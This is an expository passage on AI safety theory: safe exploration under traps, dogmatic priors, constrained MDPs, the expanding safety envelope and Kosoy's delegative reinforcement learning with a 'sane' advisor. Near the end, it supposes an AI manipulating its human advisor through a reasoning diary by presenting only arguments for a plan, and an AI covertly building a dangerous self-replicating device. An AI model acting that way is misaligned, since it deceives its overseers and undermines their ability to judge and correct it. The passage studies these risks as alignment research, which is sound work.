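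Kosoy looked for ways to go beyond reversibility. One possibility is that an agent can work out the whole environment by studying the part it can safely explore. But very many priors allow this, and Kosoy had no criterion for choosing among them. Another idea uses analytic functions, a class of smooth functions that includes polynomials and sine waves. The exact values of such a function on one interval determine it everywhere, whereas testing a computer program over some range may miss an "if" clause that takes effect only outside that range.

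But real measurements are never exact, and small errors can grow quickly. The functions x and x + x²⁰/1,000,000 differ by at most one millionth between 0 and 1, but by about 1 at x = 2 and by 100 trillion at x = 10. An agent would also need to know a limit on how fast such differences can grow in the real world. Kosoy noted that even when an environment of this kind is known, finding the best policy is computationally infeasible in general.

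### When the assumption is empty

A theorem could assume that some base policy avoids traps in the true environment. Kosoy admitted that this assumption is not very restrictive. For any learnable class, one can take the learning algorithm itself as the base policy, and the assumption then allows at least every environment in that class. The reasoning becomes circular, because the agent avoids traps on the assumption that its own policy avoids them. The assumption excludes something only if the base policy must also meet an independent condition, such as low computational complexity.

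The same problem affects the idea that people will always know enough about a danger by the time they face it. Kosoy was unsure whether this idea adds anything to the assumption that the prior is learnable. The layered proposal is stronger if someone names the learners and their error rates in advance, because it could then turn out to be false. It explains nothing if someone picks them afterwards to fit a history without disasters.

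Kosoy tested the general idea with a version of the two-button problem in which the agent goes to hell unless it presses a button within a minute. A learnable class can contain at most one of the two environments, so a class that treats the buttons symmetrically must exclude both. Kosoy asked Taylor what sort of assumption could rule them both out. The laws of physics don't obviously provide one, since they are equally compatible with either wiring behind the panel.

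Taylor would keep both environments and give up the guarantee. She preferred an agent like AIXI, which acts on a fixed prior and need not do well in every environment in a broad class. She thought favourable environments were fine to study, but objected to treating an algorithm that handles only those as safe in the real world, because she did not expect the real world to be favourable.

Kosoy argues that if an agent does well only on average over a prior, its success in this particular world looks like a coincidence. Taylor first answered that evolution tries many simple priors and keeps those that work. She later agreed that this doesn't explain why any simple prior does well in this universe at all. An agent with unlimited computing power could start out knowing physics, if physics is simple enough, but she saw no similar argument for agents with limited computing power.

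## Building knowledge of traps into the agent

The kind of agent Taylor preferred acts on a fixed prior and may fail in some environments. Its only knowledge of traps is in the probabilities its designer gave it. A designer can also supply this knowledge more directly, as a constraint, a safe policy or a set of safe states. Some algorithms let the agent enlarge the set of safe states as it learns.

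### Acting on the prior

A Bayes-optimal policy exists whether or not there are traps. It is the best policy for the single environment formed by averaging the environments in the hypothesis class, weighted by the prior. This definition does not require regret to go to zero.

In the two-button problem, suppose the prior gives a 90% chance that A is the good button. An agent that presses A with probability p has an expected value of

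0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

This is highest at p = 1, so the Bayes-optimal agent always presses A. Its average regret is 0.1. If B is the good button, its regret is 1, twice that of an agent that tosses a coin.

Suppose a thousand such agents each face a separate panel, and the 90/10 odds are right. About a hundred of them lose everything, and no other policy does better on average. If they all face copies of the same panel instead, either none of them loses anything or they all lose everything. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the second is much more worrying. The agents would press A with the same confidence even if the odds were wrong.

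### How hard the best policy is to compute

When there are no traps, a designer with an explicit list of possible MDPs can use Thompson sampling, which runs in polynomial time and, over a long horizon, does about as well as the Bayes-optimal policy. This fails when there are traps, as Taylor's example of nuclear war showed. Kosoy asked on a theoretical computer science forum whether another efficient algorithm could come close to Bayes-optimality. An answer showed that the problem is NP-hard even if every hypothesis is deterministic. If NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, as is widely believed, then with N hypotheses every efficient algorithm has an error of at least order 1/N.

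An example with a panel of switches shows where the difficulty comes from. The agent sets the switches one at a time and cannot change them later. There are N hypotheses, each with its own rule, such as "switch 1 on, or switch 4 off, or switch 7 on". If the switch settings meet at least one of the three conditions in the true rule, a machine starts and gives the agent a reward of 1 per step forever. Otherwise the machine never starts.

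An agent that knew the true rule could start the machine easily. An agent that considers all N rules equally likely should choose the setting that satisfies the most rules, and the expected value of that choice is close to the share of rules satisfied. The best value is close to 1 if some setting satisfies every rule, and at most 1 − 1/N otherwise. Deciding which case holds is 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that even when some setting satisfies every rule, finding one that satisfies noticeably more than 7/8 of them is NP-hard. If each rule involves three different switches, setting the switches by coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the rules on average.

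In a deterministic problem, the agent needs to track only its state and which hypotheses are still possible. Ten hypotheses allow at most 1,023 sets of remaining hypotheses, which a computer can handle easily, but a hundred allow about 10³⁰. Many practical problems also have more structure than the switches. Brunskill reports in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* that one can compute the Bayes-optimal policy efficiently in many problems with a finite set of possible worlds.

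Finding the best policy is still computationally hard when the agent optimises for the worst case instead of the average. Brice and Chatterjee (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, study an agent that sees only part of its state and faces an adversary who picks the environment from a finite list. Finding the best policy in this setting is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-hard puzzle above and probably harder. They also prove that with n environments the agent never needs to randomise over more than n deterministic policies. In the two-button example, the coin toss chooses between two such policies, "press A" and "press B". According to *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026), the problem remains NP-complete when all transitions and observations are deterministic.

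### Priors that forbid exploration

Even with unlimited computing power, a Bayes-optimal agent can behave absurdly if its prior is bad. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that for any computable policy π, there is a prior under which AIXI follows π as long as the expected future reward from π stays above a tiny threshold ε. They call this a dogmatic prior because it makes the agent stick to an arbitrary policy by assigning high probability to deviations leading to hell, where reward is zero forever.

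Their construction starts from an ordinary universal prior, which gives every computable environment some probability. It then adds a lot of weight to one more environment. This environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. While the agent follows π, its beliefs are divided as follows.

| Hypothesis | Probability | For ε = 0.1 |
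|---|---|---|
| Any deviation from π leads to hell | 1/(1 + ε) | 0.909 |
| The ordinary prior is right | ε/(1 + ε) | 0.091 |

Both hypotheses predict the same observations for an agent that follows π, so these probabilities never change. Deviating is worth at most 0.091, even if the ordinary prior predicts the maximum reward for it. A pump controller whose π is "always use the normal setting" will therefore keep getting a reward of 0.2 per step, although a higher setting might be harmless and earn 1.

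The dogmatic prior doesn't exclude any computable environment, and it corresponds to a particular choice of programming language for measuring simplicity. In prediction, changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that no such result holds for AIXI, because the choice of language can bring its performance arbitrarily close to that of any computable policy, however bad. They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that never does anything useful.

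A designer could use the construction by choosing a safe policy as π. The agent would then behave safely while things went reasonably well, but it would never learn whether anything else was also safe. If its prospects under π fell below ε, the theorem would no longer guarantee that it followed π, so the protection might end in an emergency, when it was most needed.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, as a remedy for dogmatic priors. This works if the hell that the prior predicts does not exist. But an agent that tests such predictions by acting will also try actions that really do lead to hell. Leike and colleagues proved sublinear regret for Thompson sampling only in environments where the agent can recover from mistakes.

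### When a prior with traps is learnable

Under some priors with traps, the agent can safely find out which actions to avoid, as it could by looking at the panel before pressing. It then faces neither the gamble nor the paralysis.

It can be very hard to tell whether a prior is learnable. In the switch problem, the best policy under each rule has a value close to 1, so the agent's average regret is roughly the share of rules that its setting fails to satisfy. The prior is learnable exactly when a single setting satisfies all the rules. Checking learnability is therefore NP-hard too, as Kosoy noted. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) studies the related problem of deciding whether a single policy can achieve a given long-run goal with probability 1 in every MDP on a finite list. It shows that this problem is PSPACE-complete for a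 broad family of goals about what happens infinitely often.

An unlearnable prior may still have a learnable part. Suppose the good button turns on the power for two pumps, and the agent does not know which pump delivers more water. There are four hypotheses, one for each combination of good button and better pump. The agent can compare the pumps, but its average regret cannot go to zero because it cannot compare the buttons.

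Kosoy suggests regrouping such hypotheses. One can merge each pair that differs only in the buttons into a single hypothesis, in which chance decides which button is good. The two merged hypotheses form a learnable prior, and regret now measures only how quickly the agent learns about the pumps. The averaged environment is the same as before, so the Bayes-optimal policy is too. Regrouping lets theorists study learning speed in the presence of traps, but the agent is as likely as before to press the wrong button.

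### Constraints and safe policies known in advance

A designer who knows which actions are dangerous can simply forbid them. The usual framework is the constrained MDP, which adds a second score g to the reward. The agent must maximise its expected total reward subject to

expected total of g ≥ α,

where the threshold α states how much safety is required. There can be several such constraints at once.

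The threshold α has to be chosen with care because it applies to an average. Suppose a pump runs for 20 steps a day, and g is 1 on each step at which its pressure is within the limit. A threshold of 19 allows a policy that exceeds the limit on one step every day, but it also allows one that exceeds the limit all day on one day in 20 and stays within it on the rest. If exceeding the limit once can crack the casing, α has to be 20.

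Plaut and colleagues sort earlier guarantees of this type by what the agent knows in advance. Some assume that the agent knows the exact constraint, and therefore which actions cause a catastrophe. Others assume that it knows one fully safe policy and that the environment resets periodically. An agent with a safe policy can follow it while gathering data, then switch to a policy with higher reward once even a pessimistic estimate shows that the new policy meets the constraint.

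*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) considers an agent that lacks part of this knowledge, the threshold α, such as a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic rules. The agent estimates α from noisy samples of it that it receives as it acts. Over T episodes, both its regret and its total violation of the constraint grow roughly as √T.

For 10,000 episodes, √T is 100, so ignoring constants and logarithms, the average violation is about 0.01 per episode. This is a good result if each violation does little harm, but the agent can't recover from even one violation if it is a trap. Episodes that are safer than required can also offset unsafe ones in the total. Zuo and He's algorithm has a cautious variant that treats the threshold as higher than estimated, which reduces both violations and reward, but the agent still begins a new episode after every failure.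 Plaut and colleagues' agent needs neither resets nor prior knowledge of the environment, but it can ask a mentor.

### Keeping a way back

A designer who has no list of dangerous actions might require the agent never to go anywhere it cannot return from. Moldovan and Abbeel (*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, 2012) call a policy δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return to its home state with probability at least δ. For a model helicopter learning to fly, the home state is standing undamaged on the ground. The probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

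They show why three simpler definitions fail. The first labels each action as safe or unsafe, which ignores how often the agent uses it. If an action has a 5% chance of wrecking the agent each time, the agent survives four uses with probability 0.81 and five with probability 0.77, so a threshold of δ = 0.8 allows four uses but not five.

The definition of δ-safety also requires a single return policy that works with high enough probability across the hypotheses. It is not enough for some way back to exist under each one. Suppose the agent climbs down into a ravine with two exits, knowing that one leads home and the other over a cliff, but not which is which. A route home certainly exists, but the agent faces the two-button problem again.

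The third mistake is to plan with average transition probabilities. Suppose a rover can drop to a ledge, and there is an 80% chance that the step back up is low enough to climb. In the averaged MDP, each attempt to climb succeeds with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to return. In reality the step's height doesn't change between attempts, so if it is too high, every attempt fails.

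Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, also by a reduction from 3SAT. They therefore use a stricter condition that is efficient to check. It keeps the averaged MDP but adds a penalty for each uncertain transition. For the ledge, the penalty is 2 · 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. The expected number of attempts in the averaged MDP is 1.25, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated chance of returning is 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the estimate is conservative. A rover with δ = 0.7 would stay off the ledge even though going there meets the original condition.

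They tested the method in simulations of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km map of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees. They measured success by how much the rover reduced the uncertainty in its height map over 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
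| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Planning with average transition probabilities did just as badly, even with a required 0.98 chance of being able to return. Requiring a chance of 1 made exploration impossible because some risk was always present. The rover replans after every step, and the guarantee applies to each plan separately. If a hundred plans each carried an independent 2% risk of no return, the chance of avoiding that outcome every time would be only 13%.

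### Growing a safe set from measurements

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, give a guarantee for the whole run, but under stronger assumptions. Transitions are deterministic, and the agent knows where each action leads. Each state s has a safety value r(s), which must stay above a threshold h. The agent does not know these values, but it can take noisy measurements of them in the states it visits. It starts in a set of states known to be safe and can travel between any two of them without leaving the set.

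They also assume that safety varies smoothly, so that r changes by at most L per unit of distance. If a measured state s′ has a safety of at least l(s′), then a state s at distance d is safe whenever

l(s′) − L · d ≥ h.

Suppose a rover needs ground with a firmness of at least 2, and firmness changes by at most 1 per metre. If the rover measures at least 5 where it stands, everything within 3 metres is firm enough. The rover drives 3 metres east, measures at least 4 there, and can go 2 metres further. If it then measures 2.5, it can go only half a metre further. Near the edge of a marsh the steps become tiny, and the rover never reaches the firm ground on the other side, because every route crosses the marsh.

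The agent must also be able to reach a new state from the current safe set and return to that set safely. This keeps the rover out of a crater with a firm floor but walls too steep to climb. Among the permitted states that might enlarge the set, the agent goes to the one whose safety is most uncertain, takes a measurement and updates its estimates.

With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted chance of failure, the agent never visits an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it has also found every state that it could have classified as safe from its starting set, up to a chosen accuracy. In a simulation on a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, a rover using the method explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. Without the requirement to keep a way back, the rover quickly got stuck, and without the safety threshold, it drove over the edge of a crater. The guarantee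 does not cover these results, because the simulation used narrower safety margins than the theorem requires to avoid very slow exploration.

The safety guarantee depends on the smoothness assumption, which Turchetta and colleagues consider necessary in some form. The agent can't use button A to predict button B if the two can differ completely. If a rover uses too small a value of L, it can wrongly calculate that the ground ahead is safe and drive off a cliff.

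### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy's "expanding safety envelope" applies a similar idea to an explicit list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is an MDP with a list of safe actions for each state. None of these actions may be a trap under that hypothesis, and at least one in each state must be Blackwell-optimal. The agent picks at random from the actions that are on the lists of all remaining hypotheses. Once it has settled into a set of states and learned how they work, it discards the hypotheses that its observations contradict. The remaining lists may then have more actions in common, so the agent repeats the process with the larger set.

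Suppose a robot starts in a hall, where it earns 0.2 per step. One of the hall's two doors leads to a workshop, where the robot earns 0.4 per step, and the other leads to a pit, where it earns 0 forever. One of the workshop's two hatches leads to a vault, where it earns 1 per step forever, and the other leads to the pit. Each room has a lamp that the robot can safely switch on, and it can always return from the workshop to the hall. There are four hypotheses, one for each combination of safe door and safe hatch.

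| Hypothesis | Hall lamp | Door to the workshop | Workshop lamp | Hatch to the vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Left | Green | Front |
| 2 | Green | Left | Red | Rear |
| 3 | Red | Right | Green | Front |
| 4 | Red | Right | Green | Rear |

If hypothesis 1 is true, the process goes as follows.

| Round | Hypotheses left | Newly usable actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Switch on the hall lamp | Green, which rules out 3 and 4 |
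| 2 | 1, 2 | Left door; then the workshop lamp and the way back | Green, which rules out 2 |
| 3 | 1 | Front hatch | The robot reaches the vault |

Each door was a potential trap at the start, yet the robot reached the vault without ever risking the pit.

If hypothesis 3 is true, the hall lamp is red and the robot takes the right door. The workshop lamp is green, as hypotheses 3 and 4 both predict. The two hypotheses make different predictions about both hatches, so no new action becomes available and the set stops growing. The robot stays out of the pit but never earns more than 0.4 per step. A Bayes-optimal agent that considered the two hypotheses equally likely would try a hatch, since the expected reward of 0.5 is better than 0.4. No algorithm could do well under both hypotheses, so the prior is to blame here rather than the method.

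A designer can check whether the process succeeds before switching the robot on. This takes only polynomial time, unlike checking whether a prior is learnable. For each hypothesis, the designer needs to work out which sets of states the robot might settle into. These sets do not overlap, so there are never more of them than there are states.

The method gains this efficiency at the risk of failing on a learnable prior. Suppose the hall has a main door that leads to the vault under every hypothesis, and a side door that leads to a room with two buttons. One button opens the vault and the other opens the pit, but the hypotheses disagree about which is which. Someone who knew the right button would lose only a step by taking the side door, so it is not a trap under any single hypothesis. But an agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true should never go through it. If the side door is on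 every list, the envelope method may send the robot into the room, where the lists have no action in common, as in the ravine with two exits.

The designer can fix this example by leaving the side door off the lists. This is allowed because the main door is the faster route and therefore Blackwell-optimal. However, no efficient method can choose the right lists for every learnable prior, because such a method would also solve the switch problem.

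Requiring unanimity can also make the method too cautious. If there is a fifth hypothesis, with a probability of one in a billion, under which the lamp in the hall is deadly, the robot can do nothing. Kosoy asks whether one could efficiently find the most probable subset of hypotheses on which the method works, and speculates that only an approximation is feasible. An agent that ignored the remaining hypotheses would accept a known risk of entering a trap. If it did enter one, Kosoy would want it at least to notice its error and avoid further traps.

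The same approach might help where mistakes cause large losses but can be repaired. Regret bounds such as UCRL2's depend on the diameter, so a single action that takes 10,000 steps to undo worsens the guarantee for the whole environment, even if the agent could easily learn to avoid it. Kosoy proposes treating such actions almost like traps, with the agent optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty it can resolve only with a large loss. Kosoy left open what regret bounds this would give.

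When the hypotheses are a short list of small MDPs, a computer can work out which actions are safe under each one, so the designer supplies knowledge of traps by choosing the list. If the list omits the true environment, an action that is safe under every hypothesis may still be deadly. Few people could write such a list for a hospital or a power grid, but an experienced operator can often show which actions are safe, and an agent can use that advice instead of the list.

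## Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

In delegative reinforcement learning, an agent learns about traps from an advisor, such as the operator whose work it is taking over. At each step, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the advisor. When it delegates, it observes the advisor's action and the new state. Clouse studied this arrangement in 1997 under the name "ask for help", and Kosoy proved what seems to be the first regret bound for it. The intended uses are tasks like surgery or controlling a spacecraft, where one mistake can be fatal and no simulation is accurate enough to train in. The bound holds without resets and in worlds with traps, but only for a certain kind of advisor.

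### The sane advisor

Let υ(a | s) be the probability that the advisor takes action a in state s. Kosoy calls the advisor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- υ(a | s) is zero for every action that is a trap
- υ(a | s) is greater than ε for at least one Blackwell-optimal action.

An ε-sane advisor can perform very badly. In the pump example, the high setting blows a fuse and leaves the pump idle for ten steps, and the maximum setting cracks the casing. An advisor who chooses the normal setting 10% of the time, the high setting 90% of the time and the maximum setting never is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1, but under this advisor the pump runs only a tenth of the time.

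An agent that always delegated to this advisor would never crack the casing, but it would lose 0.9 of the reward per step forever. Kosoy makes the same point with a bandit, where no action is a trap and even an advisor who chooses at random is sane. To reach low regret, the agent must learn from the advisor which actions are safe and then find out for itself which of those are best.

### How the agent decides when to ask

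The agent starts with a list of N equally likely hypotheses. Each hypothesis combines a table of transition probabilities with a policy for the advisor, who must be ε-sane in that environment. The agent knows the reward of every state from the start. For each hypothesis, it also has a Blackwell-optimal policy that uses only actions the advisor would take with probability above ε. It then works as follows:

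1. At the start of each interval of m steps, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs.
2. At each step, it looks up the action that the optimal policy for this hypothesis recommends.
3. If the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action.
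5. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes only actions that pass the test in step 3, and delegates when none do.

This is Thompson sampling with a safety check. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, any action that passes the check is one the real advisor might take, so it cannot be a trap. The agent can take such an action without having seen the advisor take it in that state. For example, if the agent works out which hypothesis is true in one part of a plant, it can use that knowledge in another part.

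The agent drops improbable hypotheses, which prevents the paralysis that a single far-fetched hypothesis can cause in the expanding safety envelope. But it accepts a small risk of dropping the true hypothesis.

When the hypotheses are given as an explicit list, the agent needs little computation at each step, whereas finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard. The advisor makes the problem easier. In the switch problem, for example, the advisor knows the true rule, so the agent never has to search for a setting that satisfies as many rules as possible.

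### One delegation solves the two-button problem

In the two-button problem, a sane advisor always presses the good button, because the other one is a trap. Suppose the agent draws the hypothesis that A is good, and therefore wants to press A. It delegates first, because the advisor would never press A if B were good. If the advisor presses A, the probability that B is good falls from 1/2 to 0, and the agent presses A itself from then on. If the advisor presses B, the agent learns that B is the good button. In both environments, the agent has zero regret after a single delegation, while its worst-case regret without an advisor was at least γ/2.

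The second condition on the advisor matters once there is a third button. Suppose this button wastes one step's reward and does nothing else, and the agent considers all six ways of assigning the three roles. The advisor presses the good button 10% of the time and the wasteful one 90% of the time. The first delegation will probably reveal the wasteful button. Two hypotheses then remain, differing in which of the other buttons is deadly, so the agent keeps delegating until the advisor presses the good one. On average, this takes ten delegations and wastes nine steps' reward, which is negligible over a long horizon. If the advisor never pressed the good button, the agent would delegate forever.

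### The regret bound

Let |A| be the number of actions, and let τ measure the worst repairable error, averaged over the hypotheses. (For the pump with the blown fuse, this measure was 10.) Kosoy's Theorem 1 states that for some constant C, and for γ close enough to 1, the regret averaged over the N hypotheses is at most

C · [ηN + τ/m + √((1 − γ) · m · ln N / η) + ((1 − γ) · m · ln N / η²) · (1/ε + |A|)].

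Each term bounds a different loss.

| Term | Where the loss comes from |
|---|---|
| ηN | The agent may drop the true hypothesis |
| τ/m | An interval may end in a state that takes time to recover from |
| √((1 − γ) · m · ln N / η) | The agent follows wrong hypotheses until it learns better |
| ((1 − γ) · m · ln N / η²) · (1/ε + \|A\|) | The advisor may choose poorly when the agent delegates |

Longer intervals reduce the second term but increase the last two, because the agent follows a wrong hypothesis for longer. A lower threshold η makes the agent less likely to drop the true hypothesis, but leaves more hypotheses on the list, which causes more delegations.

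The theorem also limits how often the agent delegates. The probability of more than K delegations, again averaged over the hypotheses, is at most

C · [ηN + (ln N / (Kη)) · (1/ε + |A|)].

The proof limits the number of delegations by measuring how much the agent learns from each one. The agent's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln N. When the agent wants to take an action but has to delegate, the advisor takes that action with probability above ε under the hypothesis the agent is following, and never takes it under at least one other hypothesis. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, because the agent would otherwise have dropped them. Observing the advisor's choice therefore reduces the agent's uncertainty by at least about ηε/e on average for small ε, where e ≈ 2.718. The total reduction cannot exceed ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most about e · ln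 N / (ηε).

With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and fewer than ten actions, the exact version of this limit is about 6,100 delegations, however long the agent runs. But this calculation assumes that the agent never discards the true hypothesis. The probability that it does is at most η(N − 1), or 9% here, and the agent might then enter a trap. Planning further ahead therefore requires a lower η, which makes the agent more cautious.

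### How the bound grows

Corollary 1 chooses η and m to balance these losses. As γ approaches 1, η shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and m grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If 1 − γ is at most ((τ + 1)³ / (N² ln N)) · min(ε, 1/|A|), then under every hypothesis on the list

regret < C · Ξ · (1 − γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (τ + 1)]^(1/4).

The probability of more than K delegations is then at most

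C · [Ξ · (1 − γ)^(1/4) + (1/K) · (N⁶ · (ln N)³ · (1/ε + |A|)³ / (1 − γ))^(1/4)].

Regret here ranges from 0 to 1 and goes to zero as the planning horizon grows, so the agent learns despite the traps. The regret bound shrinks slowly, however, since halving it takes a horizon sixteen times longer. The number of delegations grows with the fourth root of the horizon. Lengthening the horizon from 10,000 steps to 100 million divides the regret bound by ten and multiplies the delegations by about ten, so the share of steps on which the agent delegates falls by a factor of about a thousand.

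The number of hypotheses, N, matters far more, because keeping the same bound requires the horizon to grow in proportion to N⁶ · ln N. The table shows when the bound falls below 1, the largest possible regret, for ε = 0.1, three actions and τ = 10. Kosoy gives no value for C, so the table assumes C = 1.

| Hypotheses | Horizon at which the bound falls below 1 | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
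| 2 | 6,300 steps | 1.8 hours |
| 10 | 330 million steps | 10 years |
| 100 | 660 trillion steps | 21 million years |

Much of this growth comes from turning an average guarantee into a worst-case one, which multiplies the bound by N. For the average regret over the prior, the horizon only has to grow in proportion to N² · ln N. The algorithm may also do much better than the bound, as it does with the two buttons. Kosoy expects one could also derive bounds that depend on the number of states and actions instead of hypotheses.

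### From a nearly rational advisor to a sane one

The 2019 theorem grew out of several posts from 2017. In Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent does not know the reward function and never observes rewards. The advisor knows the rewards and the environment, so the agent has to learn what is good, as well as what is safe, from the advisor's choices. The result covers general environments, not only MDPs, but it assumes a much more rational advisor than the 2019 theorem does.

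A "soft maximiser" meets this assumption. Such an advisor can make any mistake, but the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the share of future value it would lose. An action that loses a share x more than another is less likely by a factor of e^(βx), where β measures the advisor's rationality. The theorem requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the planning horizon.

Suppose one of three buttons is a trap, a wasteful one earns nothing for a step and a good one earns 1. Let t = 1,000 and β = 100, which equals t^(2/3). The advisor presses the trap with a probability of roughly e^(−100), because doing so loses all the reward. The wasteful button loses only a thousandth of the total, so the advisor presses the good button only about 1.1 times as often as the wasteful one. The advisor, and any agent that always delegated to it, would therefore earn little more than half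 the reward. The agent can do better by counting how often the advisor presses each button and then pressing only the most frequent one.

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. Suppose the agent delegates whenever each of its own options has an expected loss above 1/(β · t^(1/x)). Over about t steps, it then loses at most about t^(1 − 1/x)/β by acting alone. It delegates at most about t^(2/x) times and loses up to about 1/β each time, or t^(2/x)/β in total. The two bounds are equal when x = 3. Both are then t^(2/3)/β, so they go to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

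The same post considers an advisor who is uncertain about the environment. If the agent's prior treats the advisor's beliefs as well calibrated, the agent does as well as possible according to those beliefs. If the advisor wrongly believes that a button is safe, the agent may share the mistake. Kosoy considers this arguably the best one can expect, and later used a similar standard in the Hippocratic principle. Using an advisor also lets designers pass on their knowledge without writing out an elaborate prior.

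A few months later, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) replaced the nearly rational advisor with the sane one. This requires the agent to observe its rewards and the environment to be a finite MDP. Total regret over n steps also grows somewhat faster, as n^(3/4) instead of n^(2/3). Ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 instead of 10,000 over a million steps.

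The post also allows for corrupt states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable. The advisor only has to be sane in uncorrupted states, but must never take an action there that might lead to corruption. There must also be an almost optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption. When planning, the agent treats every corrupt state as inescapable, with a reward of zero.

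The household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower has two hypotheses, that standing in the shower really is the best thing to do and that the shower corrupts its sensor. It can't tell from the observed reward which is true. Under the first hypothesis, an advisor with ε = 0.1 would enter the shower more than 10% of the time, while under the second the advisor would never enter it. When the robot delegates, the advisor bakes cakes instead. Each time this happens, the odds of the first hypothesis against the second fall by at least 10%, so after 44 delegations they are below one in a hundred.

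### Catastrophes already under way

Kosoy noted in the same post that humans do not meet even the weaker requirement, since a sane advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. This is a serious limitation if people want an AI system to prevent a disaster they cannot prevent themselves. Kosoy's *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017) explains that when a catastrophe may happen at any moment, every delay loses some long-term value, so a sane advisor must already know the best response.

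The post proposes dividing the uncorrupted states into safe ones, where the catastrophe is no longer a threat, and dangerous ones, where it still is. In dangerous states, the advisor may lose long-term value at a limited rate. Under certain conditions, the agent then prevents the catastrophe with probability close to 1, even though the advisor alone would almost certainly fail.

Suppose a dam has a one-in-10,000 chance of bursting at each step. To drain it, an operator has to set 20 gates correctly in a row. Each gate has three positions: one is right, one sends the operator back to the first gate, and one bursts the dam. The advisor never chooses the position that bursts the dam and chooses at random between the other two.

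The advisor would need about two million steps on average to get 20 gates right in a row, and the probability that the dam bursts first is above 99%. An agent that remembers which positions were right has to delegate only at the first gate it has not yet solved, on average twice per gate. It drains the dam in about 230 steps on average, including the steps to get back to that gate after each error, and the probability that the dam bursts first is at most 2.3%.

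The advisor in this example still has to recognise and avoid the position that would burst the dam, because the agent can make up for an advisor who is slow and forgetful, but not for one who doesn't know what is deadly.

### Advisors in situations the AI has created

The definition of ε-sanity applies to every state, including those that only the agent would bring about. Participants in the 2018 discussion of Kosoy's research agenda asked why anyone should expect an advisor to be safe in such states. Suppose an AI system has half-built a nuclear reactor and then delegates the next step to someone who does not understand reactors. That person may be careful in everyday life and still not know which actions are safe.

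Kosoy described part of the problem in terms of memory. People act on their intentions and half-finished reasoning as well as on what has happened so far. If the AI acts for someone, that person misses the thoughts they would have had while doing the work, even if the AI did exactly what they would have done. If they then take over, they may not know how to continue safely.

Kosoy's solution is for the advisor to keep a diary that records this reasoning as fully as possible, and for the model to treat the diary as part of the environment. The advisor would never build a reactor without first writing down or reading an explanation of how it works. Since the AI does only what the advisor might do, it would also have to write an explanation first, and the advisor could read it before taking over. One participant objected that this amounts to requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy largely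 agreed, but thought it an advantage that transparency follows from the framework without a separate technique.

The diary has to be "cheap talk", meaning that writing in it has no side effects on the world. The AI can write only explanations that the advisor might have produced, which rules out some forms of deception but not all manipulation. For example, the AI could give every argument for a plan and none against it. Kosoy therefore considers the defence insufficient and hopes to strengthen it with research on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. No theorem covers the diary yet, and any such theorem would have to assume that the advisor stays safe after reading whatever the AI might write. This is a strong assumption, since a persuasive argument for a dangerous reactor plan might convince a tired operator.

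Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a similar case with Kosoy, in which an AI system builds a complicated device that the advisor does not recognise as a self-replicating robot designed to turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy replied that a cautious advisor would not build something they did not understand, so the AI would not build it either. Under this approach, people are protected because the AI is limited to plans that the advisor can understand. If the advisor would never take the best action, the second condition of ε-sanity fails, and the agent can be compared only with the best policy made up of actions that the advisor sometimes takes. When Shah asked whether the method is mainly a way to have a person review fewer actions, Kosoy said that this was more or less true of the current version.

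### Very small risks of bad advice

The 2019 theorem assumes that the advisor enters traps with a probability of exactly zero. The agent checks only whether the advisor's probability of taking an action is positive, so an action passes even if that probability is one in a billion. If that action is best under the hypothesis the agent is following, the agent takes it with certainty. Kosoy expected the proof to extend easily to advisors whose probability of taking an unsafe action is much smaller than ε, but had worked out only the case of zero.

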